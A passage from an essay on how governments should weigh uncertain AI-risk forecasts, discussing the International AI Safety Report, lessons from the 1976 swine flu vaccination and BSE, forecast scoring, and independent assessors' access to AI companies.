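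Governments also need advice from people who are not defending a company or a forecast of their own. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is meant to provide it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend particular policies.

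The report describes the range of expert opinion instead of averaging it. The first edition, from January 2025, said that some experts thought humans losing control of AI was implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest chance of happening but deserved attention because the harm would be severe. The second edition describes several possible paths to 2030, in which progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. Both editions also point out gaps in the evidence. Since a yearly report dates quickly, the team issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

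The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but those that wait for strong evidence may act too late.

This approach is honest and probably helps experts with very different views to sign the same document. But "plausible" can mean 5% to one minister and 50% to another, and nobody can check afterwards how accurate it was. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, attaches numbers to such words, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. AI experts could not defend a single number for loss of control, but they could publish the spread of their individual estimates.

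### False alarms and late warnings

How sure a government should be before it acts depends on how the cost of acting compares with the harm it would prevent. If a precaution costs $1 million and would reliably prevent $50 million in damage, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that damage exceeds 1 in 50. A government that acted just above this threshold would be responding to a false alarm about 49 times out of 50 and would still be right to act.

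People may stop listening after repeated warnings about dangers that don't occur. Stating probabilities helps them judge whether the warnings were reasonable. Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent dangers a 10% chance each. There is about a 35% chance that none of them happens, so that result would not discredit the forecast. It would discredit a forecaster who had given each danger a 50% chance, because the chance of all ten failing to happen would then be only about one in a thousand. Officials can't tell the two forecasts apart if they hear both merely as "experts warn".

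In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the decision for the government, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it, without settling what evidence should change their minds. Stockpiling the vaccine first would have greatly limited the damage from the false alarm.

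Understating a risk can do more damage than overstating it. For years British ministers assured the public that beef was safe despite BSE, or "mad cow disease". In March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably infected people, some of whom had died. An official inquiry found in 2000 that ministers had believed their own reassurances and wanted to prevent an overreaction. The public felt betrayed, and the government also lost credibility on other risks.

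Both examples favour early measures that officials can reverse. Giving assessors access, securing models against theft and preparing rules for a pause would be useful even if powerful AI arrives later than the November forecasts suggest. A long halt to development costs much more, so officials should want stronger evidence for it, but they shouldn't require certainty, since some failures may be irreversible. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a good plan must work if the crucial events come in 2027 and also if they come later.

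### Practices that outsiders can check

Forecasters can give probabilities for events in the next few months and publish a score for each. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A single score is mostly luck, so a useful record needs many forecasts, including the ones that scored badly.

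The accuracy of near-term forecasts is only partial evidence of the accuracy of distant ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI benchmarks. But someone who thinks the benchmarks measure the wrong things can expect rapid gains on them and still expect human-level AI much later.

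Research teams can announce failures as publicly as they announced the projects. Outsiders can check whether a team does this by comparing its list of projects with its published results. DeepMind's interpretability team does better on this test than MIRI or OpenAI. Funders could help by listing the grants that did not work out.

The people who make a promise should also not judge whether they kept it, as they did at the Human Brain Project. The new arrangements at AI companies avoid only the most obvious version of that problem. OpenAI still approves which Transluce staff may enter and decides whether they get more access. Even an unpaid assessor may hesitate to offend a company whose permission it needs next year. A law guaranteeing access would reduce that dependence.

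Assessors need checking too. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Assessors can at least publish their methods and make predictions that others can score. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are expected to end in mid-January 2027, and its report should list any access it requested but did not get.
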